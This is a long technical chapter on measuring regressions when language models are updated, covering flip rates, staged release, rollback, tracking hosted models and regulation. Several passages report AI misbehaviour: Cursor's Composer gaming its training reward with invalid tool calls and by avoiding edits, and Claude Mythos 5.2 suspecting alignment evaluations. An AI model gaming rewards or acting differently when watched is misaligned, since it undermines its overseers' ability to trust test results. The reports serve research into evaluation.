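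McNemar's test measures only the net change. If an update fixed 100 answers and broke 100, the statistic would be zero, even though one in eight of the old version's correct answers would now be wrong. The negative flip rate therefore needs a separate estimate. Here it is 60 out of 800, or 7.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5.9% to 9.5%. Another useful figure is the negative flip impact, which *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) defines as the share of the new version's errors that come from broken answers. In this example it is 60 out of 160, so the update introduced more than a third of the new version's errors.

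A result that isn't significant doesn't prove that an update is harmless. If the test has only ten questions about rental income, and the update breaks three and fixes none, *p* is 0.25. Conversely, if 20 subjects are tested at a threshold of 5%, about one will look significantly worse or better by chance. The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. Ten rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than ten different questions.

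### Separating real changes from random ones

A model can fail problems it previously got right even if it hasn't been updated. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 5 twice, with no update in between, on the same 18 flawed problems, all of which it should have rejected. The totals were similar, with nine rejections the first time and eight the second, but the model's verdict changed on seven problems, including four it had correctly rejected the first time.

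Suppose the old and new versions of a model each have probability *p* of answering a question correctly. If each version is run once, the chance that the old one is right and the new one is wrong is *p*(1 − *p*). A hundred questions with *p* = 0.5 would therefore produce about 25 apparent losses and 25 apparent gains. These random flips largely cancel out in the average score, but they raise the negative flip rate and make real losses harder to find.

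Asking each version the same question *K* times, as Xu and Wu did, helps separate random flips from real changes. If the success rate hasn't changed, the standard error of the difference is

√(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*)

For *p* = 0.5 and ten answers per version, the standard error of the difference is 0.22, so the versions have to differ by about 44 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With 50 answers per version, 20 points are enough.

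Always choosing the most probable token makes a model's answers more repeatable, but a single answer doesn't show how close the model was to giving a different one. *Beyond the Mean* compared this single-answer test with a repeated test, which sampled ten answers per question, for the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. The single-answer test flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them showed no reliable change in the repeated test. It also missed 179 of the 425 questions that did show a reliable change. These figures are rough, partly because ten answers per question is a small sample and partly because the paper gives two conflicting totals for the Llama questions that changed.

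Repeating every question can be expensive, so a developer may want to repeat only those that the old version got right and the new version got wrong. This makes the update look better than it is, because some of these failures will turn out to be chance, while questions the new version got right by chance still count as improvements. The questions that went from wrong to right therefore need the same number of new runs. A random sample of the questions whose results didn't change is also worth repeating, since it can reveal answers that have become less reliable but didn't fail in the first run.

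### Sorting the broken cases and deciding

The kinds of questions on which a new version does worse matter as much as their number. With Llama 3.1, more answers improved than got worse in economics, law and psychology, but in physics only about 66 improved for every 100 that got worse. In the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, law was the weak subject, with 80 answers improving for every 100 that got worse. The overall average rose in both updates, so a physics teacher or law firm relying on it could have chosen the worse version for their purpose.

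Someone who knows the subject should read the broken answers and group them by cause as well as by topic. Suppose that, of the tax assistant's 60 broken answers, 20 come from random variation, 15 are correct but in a format that another program can't read, and 10 only look wrong because the reference answer is out of date. That leaves 15 real errors. If 12 of them concern rental income, the developer has a specific fault to repair, perhaps by adding replay on that subject, and a reason to hold the release.

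Setting the conditions for release before seeing the results is safest, because a good average otherwise makes it tempting to explain away the losses. A developer might require that no previously correct answer on a list of critical questions becomes wrong, that the upper end of the interval for the negative flip rate stays below 10%, and that no important subject gets worse. The update in the example would meet the second condition, with an upper limit of 9.5%, but the rental income errors would still block its release.

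### How a steady average hides turnover

Suppose each update breaks 5% of the correct answers and fixes 30% of the wrong ones. If *a* is the accuracy before an update, the accuracy after it is

0.95*a* + 0.30(1 − *a*)

Starting from 80%, accuracy rises to 82.0%, then 83.3%, then 84.1%. It stops rising when the update breaks as many answers as it fixes:

0.05*a* = 0.30(1 − *a*), so *a* = 0.30/0.35 ≈ 86%

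From then on, each update changes about 4.3% of all cases from correct to wrong and another 4.3% from wrong to correct, or 43 each way on a test of 1,000 questions. McNemar's statistic is zero and accuracy stays flat, yet after ten updates only 60% of the answers that were correct at the start have stayed correct throughout (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). About 14% of the answers that were correct at the start are wrong in the latest version.

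If each update broke 1% of the correct answers and fixed 6% of the wrong ones, accuracy would also settle at 86%, but only 0.9% of all cases would break per update. The final accuracy depends only on the ratio between the two rates, so a developer can't tell from it how many answers change with each update.

This calculation assumes that the test and both rates stay the same from one update to the next. It also assumes that every correct answer is equally likely to become wrong, and every wrong one equally likely to become correct, whatever happened to it before. Real questions differ in how likely their answers are to change. If a small group of fragile answers keeps flipping back and forth, as Xu and Wu's mathematics results suggest can happen, the same turnover at each update would leave more than 60% of the original answers untouched.

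### Measuring a series of updates

When each update teaches a different task, a table of the model's accuracy on each task after each update shows how its performance on earlier tasks changed. In this invented example, a company trains its tax assistant on three subjects, one after another. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| | Income tax | Rental income | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
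| Before training | 70 | 42 | 35 |
| After training on income tax | 90 | 45 | 36 |
| After training on rental income | 84 | 85 | 38 |
| After training on inheritance | 86 | 77 | 88 |

Backward transfer, a measure that David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato introduced in 2017, summarises the effect of later training on earlier tasks. If *R*(*i*, *j*) is the accuracy on task *j* after stage *i*, and there are *T* tasks, then

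backward transfer = average of *R*(*T*, *j*) − *R*(*j*, *j*) over tasks 1 to *T* − 1

The last task isn't included because no training has followed it. The result here is ((86 − 90) + (77 − 85))/2 = −6 percentage points. The average across all three subjects rose at every stage, from 49% to 84%, so someone looking only at the average would have missed this loss. The full table also shows that training on rental income lowered the income tax score, and that training on inheritance partly restored it.

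Backward transfer can favour a model that learned little, because it has less to lose. In Luo and colleagues' five-task experiment, the 4-billion-weight model's backward transfer works out at about −8 points for GRPO with a KL penalty and −18 for GSPO. But the GSPO model had learned so much more that its final accuracy was still 3.7 points higher. Backward transfer therefore needs to appear alongside final accuracy. It also averages over tasks, so a gain on one can cancel a loss on another.

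### Trying to predict which answers will break

If a developer could tell when a request arrives that the new version was likely to fail where the old one would succeed, the system could send that request to the old version. Sheng and Lu tested this idea in August 2026 on five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, using models with 7 to 9 billion weights and six standard tests. The table gives the range across the five updates.

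| Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge, multiple choice | −0.6 to +14.2 | 24.7–29.3% |
| Advanced science, multiple choice | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29.4–47.2% |
| School arithmetic | +3.1 to +35.6 | 2.6–23.6% |
| Competition mathematics | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5.2–55.2% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10.4–25.4% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10.1–14.0% |

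Gemma's update raised its accuracy on the broad knowledge test by 14.2 points, but the new version missed 217 of the 880 questions the old one had answered correctly. The highest flip rate came from a minor Mistral update, which slightly raised the competition mathematics score even though the new version missed 248 of the 449 problems the old one had solved. Guessing accounts for some of the losses on the multiple-choice tests, since the old models had answered only 28–42% of the broad knowledge questions correctly. The study also collected only one answer per question from each model, so it couldn't identify correct answers that were already unstable before the update.

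Sheng and Lu compared several possible warning signals. Some used only the new model's confidence in its answer, while others compared the two versions, for instance by how much higher a probability the new model assigned to its answer than the old model did. No signal worked best on every type of task. The new model's confidence was the best signal in multiple-choice tests and was usually sufficient in school arithmetic. Comparing the two models' probabilities helped more often in competition mathematics and programming, but the benefit varied from one update to another. Combining signals rarely improved on the best single one.

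The signals were also less useful when it wasn't known whether the old answer was right, as is normally the case in a live system. On the broad knowledge test, the new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 (0.5 is chance) at identifying broken answers among those the old model had got right, but only 0.59 to 0.63 across all questions. Low confidence is also common on questions that both versions get wrong, and sending those to the old model doesn't help.

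In a trial of this selective fallback, Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. They reported three cases:

- For the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, fallback repaired 12 of 45 broken answers in school arithmetic, but overall accuracy fell by 0.3 points.
- For Llama 3 to 3.1, it repaired 8 of 26 broken programs in MBPP and left accuracy unchanged.
- For Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, it repaired 5 of 17 broken programs in HumanEval and raised accuracy by 1.8 points.

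Only the Gemma case showed a clear net gain. The method repaired five answers there but lost two good new ones, a net gain of three out of 164 problems. Sheng and Lu also chose the signal for each case after seeing the results, so a developer using the method on a new update should expect a smaller gain.

Falling back to the old model is hard to make worthwhile because a good update fixes more answers than it breaks. Gemma's update improved accuracy on HumanEval by 18.3 points, so sending a random 10% of requests to the old model would have lowered accuracy by about 1.8 points on average. A warning signal has to make up for that loss before it helps. The service also has to keep the old model running, and the comparisons require both models' internal probabilities, which closed commercial models don't provide. Fallback makes more sense when the developer already knows that the new model answers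 one type of request worse and can reliably recognise those requests.

### Training a model to break fewer answers

A developer can instead try to reduce negative flips before release. Besides training methods, *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes using an ensemble, which combines several models, or keeping the old model and choosing between its answer and the new model's for each case. Both usually make the service more expensive because they require running more than one model. With training methods, most of the cost comes from preparing the update.

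Positive-congruent training, which Yan and colleagues developed for image classifiers, penalizes the new model for departing from the old model's outputs. The penalty is stronger on training examples that the old model classified correctly, so the new model is freer to differ where the old one was wrong. This is a form of distillation with the old model as the teacher, although the new model is expected to become better than the old one.

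*MUSCLE* adapts the idea to language models fine-tuned with LoRA for a particular task. When a new base model arrives, the developer first trains new LoRA matrices for it in the usual way. A second round of training produces a "compatibility adapter". At each token of a training example, if the adapted model predicts the correct token, training keeps its probabilities close to those of the ordinary new version. If not, training moves them towards those of the old version, which may have predicted the token correctly.

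This method reduced negative flips by up to 40% in the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. But in the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, two small Microsoft models, negative flips rose slightly on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. The method also requires access to both versions and an extra round of training for every task, so a company with 50 adapters would have to train and test 50 more.

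Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, studied image classifiers that gain new categories. A classifier picks the category with the highest score, and its margin is the correct category's lead over the next best. Adding categories tends to shrink these margins, so a small change can make a previously correct answer wrong. The method adds a fixed bonus to the new categories' scores, only during training, which forces the network to learn wider margins for the old categories.

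A large bonus would make the model bad at recognising the new categories. To limit this, the developer trains a second new model without a bonus, and the final model learns from the correct outputs of both this model and the old one. The table shows results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with flip rates recalculated as shares of the old model's correct answers. Each training method has two variants, which differ in how they compare the models' outputs.

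| Method | Error on all categories | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.9% | 12.3% |
| Positive-congruent training, first variant | 32.7% | 10.9% |
| Positive-congruent training, second variant | 34.7% | 10.1% |
| Margin preservation, first variant | 32.8% | 8.2% |
| Margin preservation, second variant | 34.1% | 8.1% |

The first variant of margin preservation removed a third of the negative flips with almost no effect on overall error. The second variants of both methods produced slightly fewer negative flips than the first variants but more errors overall, so reducing negative flips can lower accuracy. Margin preservation also requires training two new models instead of one. It isn't clear how well the method would work for a language model, which writes free text and has no fixed list of old and new categories.

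All of these methods are meant to preserve the old model's correct answers, but some of those answers may no longer be correct. A developer who reuses old training examples has to remove or correct outdated facts, or the tax assistant will keep giving last year's allowance.

### What tests before release can miss

Developers often write a test only after they have seen a failure. When OpenAI identifies a problem, it creates a fixed set of tasks and runs them on later models to find regressions, but it acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation. Its GPT-4o update passed the existing tests because none tracked sycophancy.

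Even a test aimed at the right behaviour can miss a rare failure. If a failure doesn't occur in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/*n*. After a thousand trials without a failure, the true rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day in a service that answers a million requests a day. This calculation also assumes that the trials resemble users' requests. When a failure would do serious harm, the developer should search for it deliberately, with difficult and unusual requests, instead of relying on a random sample.

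An outdated test can favour the wrong version. If the tax-free allowance has changed but the reference answer hasn't, the test marks a new version wrong for giving the current figure and the old version right for giving the previous one. Developers need to date every reference answer that can change and review it before each comparison. Some tests are designed to be updated. *FutureBench* (2026), which examines what models do when documents conflict with their knowledge, can add questions about events that happen after the models' training data end.

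Leaked test questions usually favour the new version, because its more recent training data are more likely to include a public test and its answers. The new version may then appear to fix many of the old version's errors when it has only memorised the answers. Comparing the two versions on private questions written after both models' training cutoffs avoids this problem. If the new version's lead is much smaller on these questions than on a public test of similar difficulty, the public result is suspect.

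A private test also becomes less reliable each time a developer uses it to choose between candidates. Suppose 20 candidates are equally good, and each measured gain has an independent standard error of 1.3 points. On average, the highest scorer will appear about 2.4 points better than it really is, by luck alone. Testing the chosen candidate once on a separate set of questions reserved for that purpose removes this bias.

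Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't always behave differently as a result. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits, which used tools for reading a model's internal state. The auditors linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema argues that Anthropic reported little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse,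 or by how much.

This complicates comparisons between versions, because the new one may recognise tests more often than the old one, and an apparent improvement in behaviour could come partly from that. Tests can also make behaviour look worse than it is. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for ranking them even though its absolute figures were wrong.

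As models get better at noticing inconsistent data or artificial obstacles, a test scenario that seemed realistic to one generation may look staged to the next. A developer can make tests harder to recognise by building them from recorded requests, with private details removed, and from the service's real files and tools. It also helps to record how often each version mentions being tested or shows signs of suspecting it, and to compare the two versions separately on the cases where neither did.

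## Releasing an update, watching it and taking it back

Testing before release misses some faults, which appear only when real users work with the model. Developers therefore often release a new version in stages, so that a fault affects few people before someone notices it, and keep the old version ready in case they have to restore it.

### Releasing in stages

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal |
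|---|---|---|
| **Shadow running** | The new version answers copies of live requests, but users see only the old version's answers | Crashes, delays, broken formats and changed answers |
| **Small share of traffic** | Perhaps 1% of users get the new version | Faults that develop over a whole conversation or on the live machines |
| **A/B test** | Chance decides which users get the old version and which get the new one | Average differences in what people do with the answers |
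| **Full release** | Everyone gets the new version | Very rare faults, and faults that need full load |
| **Rollback** | Users return to the old version | Whether the fault disappears along with the update |

Shadow running is the safest stage, but it can't show how people would have replied to the new answers, so it tests only one turn of a conversation at a time. If the updated model can edit files or send messages, the developer has to block those actions, or the service will carry out each one twice.

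An A/B test shows how people react to an update. Jackson and colleagues report that an improved version of Cursor's Composer 1.5 wrote edits that stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, so shorter waits, rather than better code, may explain some of the satisfaction. Users can also prefer a worse model, as they did with the sycophantic GPT-4o.

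### How many requests it takes to notice a fault

Suppose a fault affects one request in 1,000, at random. The chance of at least one case in *n* requests is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

which reaches 95% at about 3,000 requests. On a service with a million requests a day, 1% of the traffic supplies that many in about seven hours.

A crash leaves a record, but a wrong answer looks like any other until somebody checks it. If an updated model gets one request in 1,000 wrong and users report one in 50 of those errors, the developer needs about 150,000 requests for a 95% chance of receiving at least one report. That report will arrive among complaints about other things.

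It takes even more requests to notice a fault that resembles errors the old version already made. Suppose 1% of answers contain a syntax error and the update raises this to 1.1%. The extra errors again affect one request in 1,000, but now the developer has to show that two rates differ. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, each version needs about

*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

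requests, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. Here that is about 163,000 per version, more than 50 times as many as it takes to see a new kind of fault once.

These figures apply if the fault affects each request independently. If it affects whole conversations instead, a hundred bad answers may all go to one user, so the developer should count users rather than requests.

### Tracking a hosted model from outside

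Customers of a hosted model see none of these stages. They send requests to a model name, and the supplier decides which version answers. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine model developers disclose about changes after release. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but only two list publicly which versions their general names currently point to. DeepSeek served ten documented releases under the name "deepseek-chat" over 19 months. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model they reach is the one described in the developer's safety report. The study measures disclosure, so it doesn't show how often suppliers change a model without telling anyone.

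The best-known attempt to measure changes in a hosted model is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10% because the June version put formatting marks around its code, and the test ran the marks along with the program. Many readers took the drop to mean that the model had become worse at programming, but with the marks removed, 70% of the June programs ran.

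The first version of the study also reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version "not prime", so the test had probably detected a change in the model's usual guess rather than a lost skill. The changes still mattered to customers, because software that expected bare code would have stopped working in June. They weren't secret, however, since the study compared versions that were openly different, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*.

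Chauvin and colleagues developed a much cheaper way to watch for undisclosed changes. They send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities that some services return for the likeliest tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, partly because of batching, so the method averages them over many requests in two periods and calculates

*S* = average over tokens of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|

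If the averages for two tokens move from −0.5 and −1.2 to −0.7 and −1.0, *S* is 0.2. To test whether chance could explain this, a program repeatedly shuffles all the samples into two new groups and counts how often these groups differ by at least as much. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of full fine-tuning, but it often missed small LoRA updates. Checking a model every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

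They then tracked 189 hosted models from ten suppliers every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per model per year. Thirty-four of these were in models with public weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. They found none in the 19 models hosted by OpenAI. No supplier confirmed a particular change, but Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

The method can't distinguish new weights from new software or chips, or show whether the answers got worse. It also needs log-probabilities, which only 23% of the models that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this requirement by searching for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely output. A tiny change in the model then visibly changes how often each token appears. This costs about a thirtieth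 as much as the next cheapest method that uses only the model's answers.

Learning whether a change matters requires repeating a test of behaviour. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, varying only the founder's name and university. A date-stamped version of GPT-4.1 received the same 5,400 requests in September 2025 and September 2026. In 2025 it gave founders from elite universities 0.47 standard deviations more money. A year later the gap was 0.37, and five weeks after that it was 0.38. A preference for French names over white American ones fell from 0.30 to zero.

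The nine effects that Facchini measured differed between the two years when tested together (*p* = 0.005), but no single effect changed significantly under the strictest test, which allowed for the small number of founder names. The records of the 2025 requests also don't include the version the server reported using, so the evidence that a fixed version changed is only suggestive. Chauvin and colleagues' finding of no change at OpenAI doesn't contradict this evidence, because their tracking ended in December 2025.

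Safety filters make outside tests harder to interpret. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, several organisations couldn't fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's filters refused some test prompts or sent them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A stricter filter could therefore make a model look less capable than it is.

### Worse answers without new weights

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of quality problems that did not come from new weights. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers faults in the software and servers that run Anthropic's models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers changes to the company's coding tool in spring 2026.

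| Began | Change | Effect | Fixed or undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | A routing error | Some short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | From 4 September |
| 25 August 2025 | A server misconfiguration | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, and syntax errors in code | 2 September |
| Late August 2025 | New code for choosing tokens | The most probable token sometimes disappeared | 4–12 September |
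| 4 March 2026 | Less reasoning by default | Users found the tool less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March 2026 | Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour | Forgetfulness and repetition | 10 April |
| 16 April 2026 | An instruction to write less | Worse code | 20 April |

The token fault came from an attempted repair. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround because the software sometimes dropped the most probable token. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper fault in a fast routine for finding the most probable tokens. The routine returned wrong results only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

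Rolling back the software for one model didn't protect the others. Anthropic reported rolling back its serving software for Claude Opus 4.1 after 56.5 hours of degraded answers, in a notice quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about language models. The dates match those of the server misconfiguration, which continued to affect Claude Sonnet 4 for another five days.

The effects of a small coding error can grow over a conversation. For example, Anthropic meant to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away, but the software deleted it on every later turn as well. The model therefore kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices.

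### Why averages hide these faults

The routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. If the model normally succeeds at 80% of tasks and the fault lowers this to 50% for the affected requests, the overall success rate falls only to 79.76%. By the sample-size formula, the developer would need about 440,000 graded requests from before the fault and as many from after it to detect this drop.

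Some users fared much worse than this average. The service tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server, so one person could get many bad answers in a row. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers made the error more common, and at the worst hour it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code while the fault lasted had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

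Anthropic gives several other reasons for the delay. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so its finished work could still pass the company's evaluations. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the team didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine change.

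In 2026, Anthropic's staff gave poor early warning of problems because not all of them were using the same product as customers. Two unrelated experiments made the reasoning fault hard to reproduce internally. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic found a 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of evaluations with individual lines of the prompt removed.

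*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a similar experience at OpenAI, which investigated complaints about its coding agent, Codex, that overall product measurements did not reflect. The Codex team found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. More sessions were relying on automatic summaries of long conversations, and accuracy fell with each summary. People were also connecting more tools to the agent, so some of the decline may have come from changes in how they used it.

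Both companies responded by making their comparisons more specific. OpenAI linked each complaint to the hardware that produced the answer and had its staff use the same setup as customers. Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

Grouping results by server can greatly reduce the number of requests that need grading. If short requests on the wrong servers succeed 50% of the time instead of 80%, the same formula requires about 36 graded requests from those servers and 36 from the others, instead of 440,000 each. But the developer has to record which server, software version and prompt produced every answer before anyone knows which of them will matter.

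### What a rollback cannot restore

Rolling back to an earlier version of a model doesn't undo what the faulty version did. Tibo describes cases in which Codex failed to edit a file, deleted it and tried to write it again. If Codex was interrupted between deleting and rewriting the file, the user could lose it, and a rollback wouldn't recover it. A service that lets a model change data therefore needs backups and a log of every action.

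Stored memories can also carry a fault into the old version. Suppose a faulty tax assistant records that a user can deduct commuting costs. After the rollback, the old version reads that note and may repeat the mistake. The same can happen if the faulty version's replies have entered the document collection or the next round of training data, unless the developer finds and removes them.

Rolling back a model may also require changing prompts that depend on the new version. Anthropic began adjusting Claude Code a few weeks before it released Opus 4.7, because each model behaves slightly differently. A customer who has rewritten a prompt to suit the new model could get poor results from using that prompt with the old one. The same applies to a document index rebuilt for a new embedding model. The safest rollback restores a model, prompt, retriever and index that have worked together before.

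Sometimes the old version is no longer available. Of the four commercial models that Facchini tested in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and service a year later. Suppliers' notice periods ranged from zero to six months. Another company may host the old model for longer. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September, according to Abraham and Bucknall. But other hosts may use different filters or numerical precision, so a customer who switches should test the model again. Customers can keep an old version for as long as they like only if its weights are public and they run it themselves.

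### Models that learn while people use them

Testing and rollback both depend on having a fixed version of the model. Cursor retrains Composer so rapidly that it almost has no fixed version, a practice Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026. Each round uses billions of tokens from conversations with the current checkpoint, and the next checkpoint can follow about five hours later.

This leaves little time to watch each checkpoint. If a service split a million requests a day evenly between the old and new versions, it would need about eight hours to detect the rise in syntax errors from 1% to 1.1%. By then, another checkpoint might have replaced the one being tested, so a developer who updates this quickly also needs to keep an older checkpoint for longer comparisons.

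Jackson and colleagues describe two faults that developed during this kind of training. At first, the training system discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool. Composer learned to make such requests when it was likely to fail a task, because this avoided a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Monitoring showed that it was making fewer edits, and Cursor changed the reward before the decline went further.

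They argue that cheating is harder to sustain with real users than in a simulation, because people notice when their work isn't getting done. This is plausible for code, since users can see whether it runs, but less convincing for advice or conversation, where people may reward an answer just because it pleases them.

Cursor still freezes and tests each checkpoint before release. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that trains LoRA matrices while the model is answering requests and loads the new values into the running service. The prototype was tested on an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model that had to follow complex rules while another model generated messages meant to persuade it to break them. The original model followed the rules 27.2% of the time, and the best training method raised this to 75.2%. Giving the model examples of earlier conversations, without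 changing its weights, resulted in 24.1%.

The model forgot little of what it had learned, losing an average of 4.2 percentage points on earlier groups of conversations. But all the groups came from the same kind of task, so the result doesn't show whether the model kept its other abilities. Each conversation could also contribute to many training steps. With one of the algorithms, reusing them for up to 25 steps helped, but allowing 50 made training unstable.

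The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that an evaluation is valid only while the model in use is the one that was tested. Its example is a coding assistant that learns from every conversation. The assistant might pick up hacking techniques from security researchers. It might also learn to refuse fewer requests, because many people who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason. Neither change requires an attacker or a decision by the developer.

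A developer can still save a copy of such a model at any moment and test it, but a thorough evaluation may take weeks, and by then the model in use will have changed. If the developer tests the live model continuously instead, the model may learn from the tests and become better at passing them. Keeping test conversations out of the training data would prevent this.

How much of an old evaluation remains useful depends on what it found. Facchini's tests of ten models, some of them repeated, found a preference for founders from elite universities in every run, but its size ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations. The preference also changed form between DeepSeek's older and newer models. Elite founders' advantage in the likelihood of being funded rose from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the difference in the amounts given to funded founders fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. Someone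 who rechecked only the amounts would have thought the preference was disappearing. These tests covered separate versions rather than one model learning continuously. A finding that a fault is absent may also not last as well as a finding that it exists.

The Oxford article suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state before it has to be evaluated again. The developer would have to measure drift from the version that was tested, not from the latest one, and on old prompts as well as new ones. The article also suggests logging what the model learns and keeping safety behaviour in a part of the network that doesn't learn. As with frozen experts, though, changes elsewhere could stop the protected part from working as before. Another proposal is to check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each update, but the article acknowledges that the tools for this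 don't yet exist.

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for action, which would also cover ordinary updates. A large change in abilities or refusals would require a full new evaluation. A measurable shift in answers to a fixed set of prompts would require new documentation. A change to a component such as the prompt, filter or retriever would require disclosure. Their thresholds are only illustrations. A supplier could also learn to keep its model's answers to the fixed prompts stable while other answers changed.

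### How regulators treat changes after approval

Medical device regulators have dealt with a narrower version of this problem. In the United States, the maker of a device normally needs new authorisation before making a significant change to it. In 2022, Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, provide a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

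For example, a company might plan to retrain an X-ray model on images from new scanners and release the retrained model only if it still detects a set share of fractures. The company could then make that change without a new application, but a change outside the plan could require one. Such plans work best for a product with a narrow purpose and a reliable test. The maker of a general assistant would find it much harder to list its future changes and say how it would test each one.

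The European Union's AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire. Before selling such a system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented don't count as substantial. Another company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties.

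Most of the rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them. For uses such as hiring, the new date would be December 2027 at the latest, so providers need to check which date applies to their product.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which include large language models. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a model that its original provider trains further still counts as the same model, and the provider has to keep its documentation up to date. A different company that modifies the model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification.

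The computing power used in an update is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, 100 harmless examples were enough to remove most of a model's refusals. Small updates can also add up. Each of the 113 updates in Li and colleagues' study used less than 3% as many tokens as the original training, but together they used about three times as many as the original training, so a threshold applied to each update separately would never have been reached. Abraham and Bucknall criticise regulators more broadly for relying on terms such as "substantial modification" without tying them to measurable changes in behaviour. They also argue that the computing threshold misses changes to prompts, filters and retrievers.

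A fixed schedule can be just as poor a guide to when a model needs a new audit. New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, and the result remains valid for up to a year. Facchini's results suggest that a supplier can change or retire the model well before then, and Facchini recommends repeating audits when the model changes. This would work only if suppliers announced every change and identified the exact version behind each answer.

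Models that learn from individual users would also make it harder to decide who is responsible for harm. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) gives the example of an insurance agent whose everyday use gradually teaches a model to discriminate against clients. The agent didn't intend the change and probably couldn't have detected it. A software company had adapted the model for insurance work, and the original developer had the expertise to prevent discrimination but no longer controlled what the model learned. Wilf-Townsend expects such cases to create pressure for regulators to monitor each user's copy of a model, which could mean monitoring the user's conversations.
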